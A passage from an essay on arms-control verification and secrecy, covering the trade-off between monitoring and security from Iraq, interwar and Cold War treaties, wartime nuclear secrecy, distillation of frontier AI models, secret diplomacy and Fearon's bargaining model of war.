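Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement. It rises when B can arm faster. If λ doubles to 0.2 and the other numbers stay the same, A must detect 43 per cent of failed attempts. A country with an advanced nuclear industry therefore needs closer monitoring than one without. A ban on nuclear weapons also requires closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter more against a rival that has none.

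### What inspections give away

If A can detect only 5 per cent of attempts from outside, it needs B's cooperation. Opening up raises the detection rate from τc to τo, which takes the place of τc in the condition above. It may also improve A's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors can find targets, recruit agents or discover that an army is weaker than it looks. If A would now rather attack an open B than return to life without a deal, S and Vp have to be worked out from the payoffs of that attack. The deal must also meet a security requirement:

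1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWn + (1 − λ)Vc] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

WoA is A's expected payoff from conflict while B is open, and Vc is B's payoff without a deal, which is again 1 in the example. The 1 at the start is the value of the current round, which passes before either side can profit from a betrayal. The left side is the sum of what A could get by exploiting B's openness and what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming. If this sum exceeds the total value on the right, no settlement can keep both states in the deal.

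With the example's numbers, the left side is 2.34 + 0.9WoA and the right side is 10. Inspections can therefore raise A's conflict payoff from 7 to at most about 8.5.

Suppose inspections let A detect half of all failed attempts, while A's payoff from conflict rises only to 7.2 and B's falls to 0.9. B's expected loss from cheating is then 0.94, more than its temptation of 0.45, and the left side of the security requirement is 8.8, below the limit of 10, so the deal works. Now suppose A learns so much from the same inspections that its payoff from conflict rises to 9. The left side of the security requirement is then 10.4, so A would exploit what it had learned and B will not let the inspectors in. Lighter inspections might keep A's payoff below 8.5, but if they detect only 10 per cent of attempts when A needs at least 16 per cent, no level of openness satisfies both sides.

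B may refuse inspections in this situation even if it would have kept the agreement. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed to protect itself in a conflict, not to hide that it is arming, since A already expects B to arm if there is no deal. They also work through a version in which both states can arm and inspect each other, and find that no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

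If inspections revealed nothing of military value, A and B could always reach a deal, however fast B could arm. Under perfect monitoring, A would learn of cheating at once and respond as quickly as it would have without an agreement, so the agreement would leave it no worse off. The assumption that A could respond just as quickly is the least realistic step in the argument. A government that closes its weapons laboratories under a treaty and lets the staff find other jobs will respond more slowly than one that never stopped, and the model does not include that delay.

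Monitoring may free A from having to trust B, but B must then trust A not to use what A's inspectors learn. Coe and Vaynman describe this as a commitment problem because A cannot bind itself to ignore a military advantage.

### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, though it planned to resume work once sanctions ended. American intelligence had little chance of confirming from outside the country that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

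Thorough inspections would have put Saddam in danger because the United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam.

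Coe and Vaynman take much of this from research by Gregory Koblentz. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Almost every time Iraq obstructed a visit, the site was a palace or had some other link to Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

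This is the best documented of the three cases because the recordings show what Iraqi leaders said in private. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted inspections and there would have been no war. This is harder to accept because, by their own account, the United States was trying to remove Saddam throughout the period, and a clean report from the inspectors might not have changed that aim. They also argue that adequate inspections were feasible because the Iraq Survey Group settled the question at modest cost after the invasion, but the Survey Group was working in an occupied country whose government had fallen.

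A neutral monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. But a government might not trust a monitor to do this, because the UN inspectors in Iraq were also meant to be neutral and the CIA used them to gather intelligence.

### Between the world wars

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships and other large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty thought inspections "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships and the size of their guns. Foreign observers might miss a small excess in tonnage, but it did not matter much.

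The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have dealt with this problem. Allied officials had closely supervised German disarmament after 1919, and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused them.

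Cabinet papers show why. The Admiralty reported in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers worried mainly about France. It was relying on Britain's promise in the Locarno treaty to help defend it against Germany, and might stop believing that promise if it saw the state of British forces. American officials similarly worried about what Japan might learn about their defences in the Philippines.

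The British worry fits the theory loosely. In the model, inspections are dangerous because the inspecting state might use what it learns in a conflict, whereas Britain feared losing credit with a friend. The basic pattern still holds, since Britain accepted limits that outsiders could check and refused limits that required inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also looked for evidence that governments had simply singled out offensive weapons for control. They found little, partly because each delegation described the weapons it depended on most as defensive.

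### The United States and the Soviet Union

American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off from the start. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA found that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets, and it tried to work out which side would gain more. A 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviet government worried mainly about revealing targets.

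In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. The SALT I agreement of 1972 required no inspections. It limited silos and submarines instead of missiles because, as Coe and Vaynman explain, satellites could reliably count launchers but not missiles. They conclude that better satellites made the deal possible.

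The balance of weapons had also changed, since a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, as they mention in a footnote. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute SALT I mainly to a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles, so American analysts struggled to tell them apart. By the end of the decade the missiles were in hardened silos, which look nothing like a space centre. Vaynman and Volpe think this happened independently of improvements in satellites. The two explanations are compatible, because a satellite helps only if there is something distinctive to photograph, but together they make SALT I a weaker test of the original theory than it first appears.

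Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure shows that the cases matter, but not how much of that money governments would have saved if inspections had been safe.

### Technology with civilian and military uses

Vaynman and Volpe ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so they sort technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector is likely to see. They apply the scheme to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

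| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

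Space technology moved into the dead zone during the 1970s. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell scientific craft from armed ones, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair or sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to show it was harmless. By then armed forces and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could disclose too much.

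Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many countries accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. West German officials worried about industrial espionage by Soviet inspectors but raised no wider military objection. They even saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany had no bomb, since Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

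The scheme works better for technologies than for countries. It puts Iraq's nuclear programme in the same category as West Germany's, but inspecting Iraq's programme threatened Saddam's life because the people and buildings involved also protected him. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows both influences. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives and where inspectors might have gathered information for an air strike.

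The researchers also sorted the technologies themselves, and whether a technology has "few" or "many" uses is partly a matter of judgement. Only two cases fall in the most favourable box. The researchers expect military AI to end up in the dead zone, since its purpose is hidden in code and it will have uses almost everywhere. They suggest limiting what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, although governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

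### Agreements that did include inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best test of whether the theory can explain an agreement with intrusive inspections. It eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many were on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites were not enough to check compliance.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. As agreement came closer a few years later, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American plants, including those working on stealth technology. Some called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving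 up on-site inspections altogether.

The treaty instead provided for continuous monitoring at the gates of one production plant on each side and more limited inspections elsewhere. Both would end after a set period, and Vaynman and Volpe point out that this limited how much either side could learn about the other's forces. The Soviet plant had made the banned SS-20 missile and would keep making the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers designed a scanner that measured the second stage through the closed canister and revealed little else. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

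The scanner is an example of what Vaynman later called demonstrable control in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). The inspected state must be able to confirm for itself that a device collects only the agreed information. A more powerful sensor can therefore make agreement harder if its owner cannot show what it collects without revealing how it works. Technology helps most when it lets states see more from outside, because this requires no new access. Better concealment has the opposite effect, because it forces the monitoring state to ask for more access.

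The theory fits the evidence so far, but it has more trouble explaining why the Soviets changed their minds. In August 1986 the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected in the Politburo that inspectors of conventional forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to believe that the armed forces wanted secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and Mikhail Gorbachev could use inspections to get more control over them. Soviet negotiators were soon offering access to the inside of missile plants, although the Americans had asked only to stand at the gates.

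Coe and Vaynman interpret this as Soviet leaders coming to see a severe trade-off as a mild one. The memoirs and Politburo records support them, but the reassessment itself needs explaining, and it came from a new leadership with a different view of its own generals. Just Security's *Arms Control After New START* argues that politics alone made the treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s possible, because the Cold War was ending. That explains the timing better than the theory does, but it doesn't explain why two governments that both wanted a treaty spent the last months of negotiations arguing about inspections after settling the limits.

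There are few other cases to compare. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the United States and Russia are the only nuclear powers that have negotiated limits on their arsenals.

### Does the theory underrate domestic politics?

Coe and Vaynman dispute the view, common among earlier scholars, that domestic opponents were to blame for the failure of arms control. They argue that hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much cheating would matter. If inspections had posed no security risk, the two governments could have adopted whatever level of inspection satisfied the most sceptical faction.

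This assumes that some level of inspection would have satisfied the treaty's opponents. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no scientist had derived either. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how opponents of a test ban seized on the possibility that a cheat could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The method was real but difficult, and opponents treated any remaining chance that it would work as a reason to reject the ban. People who dislike a treaty for other reasons can always ask for more certainty, so making inspections safer would not have won them over.

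The United States also sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted on its own soil, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad. In a 1984 debate over a chemical weapons treaty, the Defense Department favoured unimpeded access to government facilities, while the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected to proposing what the United States could not itself accept. Public negotiating positions are therefore poor evidence of how severe a government thought the trade-off was. The internal objections are better evidence, and they support Coe and Vaynman, since officials were clearly worried about what inspectors would see.

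The word "security" also covers several different things in these cases. Saddam was protecting his life, and Soviet generals were protecting their reputations. According to the American paper of 1963, Soviet leaders disliked any authority on their territory that they did not control. A model with one payoff for each state cannot separate danger to the country from danger to its leaders, and a change of leadership can remove the danger to the leaders without changing the danger to the country.

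The trade-off also does not easily explain why agreements end. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, included inspections that both sides had accepted. It expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The inspections had not obviously become more revealing since the two sides accepted them.

### When deals become possible

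In the later *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that leadership changes and domestic unrest make arms control more likely because they leave other governments less sure what to expect. The data cover about 225 agreements since 1713.

Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat. It will not sign an agreement, because even good monitoring is not worth the trouble. Then the rival gets a new leader whose intentions nobody knows, and the estimate falls to 50 per cent. An agreement is now a reasonable gamble if it includes intensive monitoring. Vaynman calls this path "risking". On the "hedging" path, two governments are at first confident of each other's restraint and rely on informal understandings. When they become less sure, they make a written agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

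The assurance game gives a similar result. In the earlier example, a government would hold back only if it saw at least a 2/3 chance that its rival would too, and monitoring lowered that threshold to 1/2. A government that puts the chance at 10 per cent races with or without monitoring. If a change of leadership raises its estimate to 50 per cent, it holds back only if there is monitoring.

Vaynman stresses that the possibility that the other side has changed is enough for an agreement, even if it has not become more trustworthy. In September 1987, three months before the INF Treaty, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. But the treaty is not evidence that uncertainty alone was enough, because Gorbachev did want an agreement. A clearer test would be a deal made with new leaders who turned out to be no more trustworthy than the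 old ones.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, say that governments can negotiate without trusting each other to comply, as long as each thinks the other sees some benefit in cooperating. Part of the disagreement with Bohr and Stimson is therefore over what counts as trust. A 50 per cent estimate reflects little trust, but more than a 10 per cent estimate does, and inspections could not help without it.

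If such openings are short, it helps to have worked out the inspections beforehand. In late 1983, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor the gates of a missile plant. This was just after the first INF talks had collapsed and well before Gorbachev came to power.

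## The view that secrecy protects and can help agreement

Bohr wanted governments to give up their secrets, and Coe and Vaynman treat secrets as something an agreement has to work around. Others think governments are often right to keep them. An early example comes from before the Manhattan Project.

### The physicists' publication ban

Leo Szilard, an unemployed physicist and Hungarian refugee, made the first attempt to keep the atomic bomb from a hostile state by secrecy. Since 1933 he had been looking for a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. In 1935 he suggested to Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, that dangerous results should circulate only among nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. As Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction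 unworkable and suspected Szilard of patenting the idea to make money.

News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. He told Joliot that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did, without mentioning secrecy. In March Joliot's team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

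Szilard and his friends then worked out a better scheme. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

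Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he expected nuclear power stations long before bombs. If his team was not first to publish, it might struggle to raise money for that work. He also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. An American news release had given him the impression that others were already publishing. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, Smyth attributes the refusal to a single letter that a journal received before all the Americans had joined.

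The physicists also faced an assurance game, in which most of them would withhold their results if the others did. Joliot published partly because he doubted that the others would. Even a plan to keep knowledge from Germany needed trust among friendly laboratories.

The next French paper, on 22 April, estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. It persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

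Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret. German scientists later made their own measurement of carbon's absorption and got it wrong. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. That summer a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began reviewing papers for the journals, without government involvement, and within weeks it had stopped American publication of sensitive fission research.

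This silence is probably the best evidence that secrecy about a dangerous technology can work. It required little sacrifice, and publishing the carbon figure would have corrected a rival's mistake. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though Germany also never committed resources to a bomb on anything like the American scale. But the silence misled allies too. After the French team fled to England, British researchers followed its lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Soviet physicists also inferred that the United States had a secret programme when well-known names disappeared from the journals.

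### Leaks and the limits of a monopoly

The Manhattan Project had very strict secrecy rules, but the design of its plutonium bomb still reached the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos as part of the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, weeks before the first test. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 closely followed that design.

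The American government deliberately released other information. It published Smyth's account, usually called the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, partly to show the project's staff what they could now discuss. Smyth left out how to assemble a bomb, but described which methods of producing uranium-235 and plutonium had worked. This spared other countries some expensive dead ends, and a Russian translation soon appeared. Soviet scientists could learn from Smyth what kinds of plant to build, and from Fuchs what to do with the material those plants produced. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. A shortage of uranium may have held it back more than any lack of knowledge.

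Fuchs's case supports a common objection to secrecy, that it can fail to keep information from a rival while still keeping one's own side ignorant. Soviet intelligence was receiving reports from Los Alamos while the American vice-president knew almost nothing about the project. But Fuchs's reports went to one government and did not help every country that might have wanted a bomb, as publication could have. A delay of a year or two also has some value to a government that can use the time.

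In a memorandum of January 1946, General Groves argued that the United States had two acceptable courses: an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons, or exclusive supremacy for itself and its dependable allies, which meant that no other country could have the bomb. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need many years to build one, but he saw that secrecy alone would not secure a permanent monopoly. He wrote that a truly realistic country would destroy a potential enemy's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Few American leaders were willing to do that, so in practice secrecy could only postpone the choice between the two courses.

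### When rivals want different things

The case for keeping a lead is stronger if no worthwhile agreement is available. Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that none is available between the United States, Russia and China. He thinks Washington wants stability to preserve the existing order, while Moscow and Beijing are arming to replace it and will not limit the forces they need to do so. In his view, greater openness about weapons would not make them more accommodating, and further dialogue may uncover more disagreements instead of resolving them.

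Trachtenberg draws on the strategist Colin Gray's maxim that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France, but has no reason to. His main historical example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. American officials hoped it would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build large offensive forces, but Trachtenberg says the greatest build-up of Soviet weapons able to strike American forces came afterwards. He also cites repeated Soviet cheating and Russia's violations of the INF and Open Skies treaties.

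In the terms of the earlier games, Trachtenberg believes that Russia and China would race even if they were sure of American restraint. He may be right about some weapons, but his evidence does not show that agreement is impossible. Much of it is hostile statements and growing arsenals, which frightened and ambitious governments alike would produce. Two governments with mostly opposing aims can also both gain from a particular limit, as Washington and Moscow did from the INF Treaty. Russia's later violation of the treaty shows that such an agreement may not last.

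Trachtenberg's complaint about enforcement is harder to answer. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring can replace trust, but this assumes that a government will respond when it detects cheating. Drawing on work by Keith Payne, Trachtenberg accuses the US government of "systemic delay" in calling out Russian violations and of saying too little about China's nuclear build-up. He wants less secrecy here, because voters cannot support a response to something they have not heard about.

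### Guarding frontier AI

The current argument for protecting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, is that a rival might copy them cheaply. Training a model is expensive, but a thief can copy its weights, the numbers that training produces, like any other file. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of another company's model, a technique called distillation.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of doing this on an industrial scale. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They got round restrictions through resellers,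 shared subscriptions and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies concluded that the extraction had made the companies' models much quicker and cheaper to develop.

Copying of this kind affects agreements as well as profits. A country with a secure lead can slow down for a while without falling behind, but it has much less room to do so if its rival can copy each new model within months. Stolen models may also reach groups that no treaty binds. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being an advantage, whereas more bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. They give this as another reason why a lead in AI might matter more than one in atomic weapons.

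They also noted in 2021 that AI was far more widely held than atomic technology had been, and that private companies were developing most of it. A company that sells access to its model has to let strangers query it. According to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but preventing a rival from buying other customers' conversations is much harder. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. As in Jervis's security dilemma, steps that Washington regards as protection may look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back.

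A company can guard its model's weights closely and still publish test results showing what the model can do, or share those results with a foreign government. The risk of theft is therefore a much stronger reason for secrecy about how to build a dangerous system than for secrecy about whether one exists.

### Closed talks

Private negotiation can help because a public offer is politically risky for a leader even if the other side rejects it. Opponents at home can attack the concession before anyone knows what the country would get in return. In private, a leader can make a concession conditional on getting something back, and can withdraw it if the other side refuses.

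The American opening to China is the standard example. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, pretended to be ill during a visit to Pakistan and flew secretly to Beijing. The two governments had no diplomatic relations, and Taiwan had powerful supporters in Nixon's party. Kissinger told the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that the United States would not support an independent Taiwan and would withdraw most of its troops from the island once the Vietnam War ended. Nixon announced the trip only after it had succeeded, and went to China the following February.

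In 1993 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) also negotiated in secret. Official talks in Washington, which journalists followed closely, had stalled. Two Israeli academics began meeting PLO officials in Norway in January, just after the Israeli parliament repealed a law against such contacts. The Israeli government could have disowned the academics if the talks had gone badly. It sent its own officials in May, and by September the two sides had recognised each other and signed a declaration of principles.

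Secrecy could not protect either agreement once it had to be carried out. When Jimmy Carter formally recognised Beijing, after more closed negotiations, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provided for continued arms sales to Taiwan. The Israeli parliament approved the first Oslo agreement by 61 votes to 50 and the second, in 1995, by 61 to 59. A month later an Israeli opponent of the agreements assassinated the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. The Palestinian group Hamas also rejected the agreements and carried out bombings. Secrecy contributed to the failure of the Oslo process because it gave neither leadership a chance to build support for what it was about to concede. The negotiators had also put off the hardest questions, including borders and Jerusalem.

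Holding talks in private is also different from concealing the facts under negotiation. In Beijing and Norway, the governments hid the meetings from outsiders so that they could be franker with each other. In the 1946 talks on atomic energy, the delegates argued largely in public while their governments hid the facts. The success of secret diplomacy is therefore no argument against Bohr, who in 1944 wanted private talks so that governments could tell each other more.

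### The Soviet pilots in Korea

Two rival governments sometimes keep a fact secret even though both know it. During the Korean War, Soviet airmen secretly fought American ones from late 1950 until the spring of 1953. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a discussion of a book by the political scientist Austin Carson, John Schuessler gives an estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel in air combat and anti-aircraft roles over the course of the war. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence soon found out. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, writes that the CIA reported up to 30,000 Russians were involved and were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily missions. The US government nevertheless kept the Soviet role secret, and declassified the documents about half a century later.

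Carson argues that both governments stayed silent because they wanted to keep the war limited. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, they might have demanded retaliation that the administration wanted to avoid. By hiding its role, Moscow also signalled that it was willing to fight but did not want a wider war. Carson tested this idea on 16 interventions, from the Spanish Civil War to Afghanistan, and Schuessler reports that it correctly explains both the outcome and the reasoning behind it in 12.

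Reviewers have raised several objections to Carson's theory. Dan Reiter thinks military needs often decide whether a state intervenes secretly or openly. China could not have rescued North Korea in 1950 with a force small enough to hide, so it intervened openly and accepted the danger of escalation. Schuessler doubts that escalation can be both as disastrous for everyone and as hard to avoid as the theory requires. If all sides dread it, domestic hawks should have less influence than Carson thinks. Winter-Levy adds that commercial satellites, smartphones and amateur investigators now make secret interventions much harder to conceal.

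This kind of concealment did not mislead either government about the other, so it avoided the main danger Bohr saw in secrecy. It did mislead voters and legislators, who could not judge a war without knowing who was fighting in it. A president can also deceive them for bad reasons as well as good ones.

### The disclosure dilemma

Secrecy also protects the sources governments use to detect cheating. A state that discovers a hidden weapons plant may want to expose it, but publishing the evidence could reveal a satellite's abilities or get an informant killed. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), call this a disclosure dilemma. A state faces one when it would gain from incriminating the violator, but others would respond by changing their behaviour in ways that hurt it.

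After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had the chance to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. In 1962 the United States won wide support by publishing aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following year, according to internal memoranda cited by Carnegie and Carson, the CIA director concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the information would help other countries act against Pakistan, but they kept it secret.

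A government can remove the sensitive details and publish only its conclusions, but these are often too vague to act on. Other countries also know that the accusing government has an interest in the outcome, and without details they have little reason to believe its claims. Sharing the full evidence only with close allies leaves out other countries whose support the government may need. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but it would also need votes from countries such as Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

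Carnegie and Carson propose giving the evidence to an international organisation that can keep it secret. The organisation checks the evidence and publishes its findings without the sensitive details. Other governments may believe these findings because the organisation has less at stake than the accuser.

A confidential channel to inspectors does not have to be perfectly secure to be useful. Suppose, for illustration, that a government gains 4 if the plant it found is exposed and loses 6 if it loses its source. Publishing would do both and leave the government 2 worse off, so it will not publish. If it tells only the inspectors, and the chance of a leak is one in four, its expected loss falls to 1.5. Even if the inspectors' verdict is worth only 3 to the government, because some countries doubt it, the government gains 1.5 by sharing what it knows.

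The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked in this way. The United States had supported the tribunal but withheld intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. Once the prosecutors had procedures for protecting such material, it shared information that helped them indict Slobodan Milošević. Almost half of the international organisations in Carnegie and Carson's data have some procedure for keeping sensitive information confidential. Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, gives the number of organisations as 106.

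The most relevant evidence for arms control comes from the IAEA. Until the early 1990s it mainly checked what governments declared about their own nuclear activities. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme it began accepting intelligence from one member about another, and American information helped it press for visits to more sites in Iran. In *Nuclear Proliferation*, a chapter of the same book, Carnegie and Carson (2020) combined new data on intelligence given to the agency with an analysis of every known case of proliferation. They found that better protection of intelligence led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

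The result on sharing is the more convincing of the two, because it follows directly from the lower risk to the source. It is hard to say how much of the decline in suspected facilities came from better protection, because the number depends on many other things. The Cold War ended at about the time the agency changed its practice, and inspectors gained wider powers during the 1990s.

Protected channels also give influence to the countries with the best intelligence. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, and according to Ethics & International Affairs, this has drawn the agency's attention towards states such as Iran and away from American allies such as Pakistan. Critics described by Carnegie Endowment (2012) saw the agency's use of intelligence as a way for Western countries to spy on weaker ones. Officials from a country opposed to Iran's nuclear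 programme then leaked a document to the Associated Press to strengthen the case against the programme, much as those critics had feared. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence services and inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification.

Governments may also keep quiet for reasons other than protecting their sources. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations can weaken the rules against nuclear proliferation by showing other countries that cheating is more common than they thought, and by making the cheat look more threatening to its neighbours. Governments that enforce the rules therefore publicise only some violations. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a government is keeping quiet for this reason, to protect a source, or to shield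 a friend. Inspectors may never learn what evidence a government has held back, though they can test what it gives them.

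## Whether secrecy makes governments misjudge their rivals

Bohr and Stimson assumed that secrecy would cause governments to misjudge each other. A government can misjudge a rival because of the rival's concealment or because of the secrecy rules it imposes on its own officials.

### How secrecy can distort an estimate

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rivals don't tell each other the truth, which could clear up many misunderstandings. War brings losses to both sides, so two states that agree on their chances of winning should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, each would suffer losses worth 10 in a war, and state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70.

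Now suppose B has secretly built a weapon that cuts A's chance of winning to 30 per cent. War is now worth 60 to B, so B will offer A at most 40. A doesn't know about the weapon and still expects 50 from fighting, so it refuses and they fight. If A had known, both would have preferred any split giving A between 20 and 40 to war.

A state with a secret weapon could tell its rival about it, but a state without one would gain by making the same claim, so the rival has little reason to believe it. The state could prove its claim by showing the weapon, but the rival might then work out how to counter it. Weak states therefore have a reason to exaggerate their strength, and strong states sometimes have a reason to hide theirs.

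Fearon's other explanation for war is the commitment problem, which can lead two states to fight even if they agree on the facts. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem. If that is right, perfect information would remove only the smaller part of the danger.

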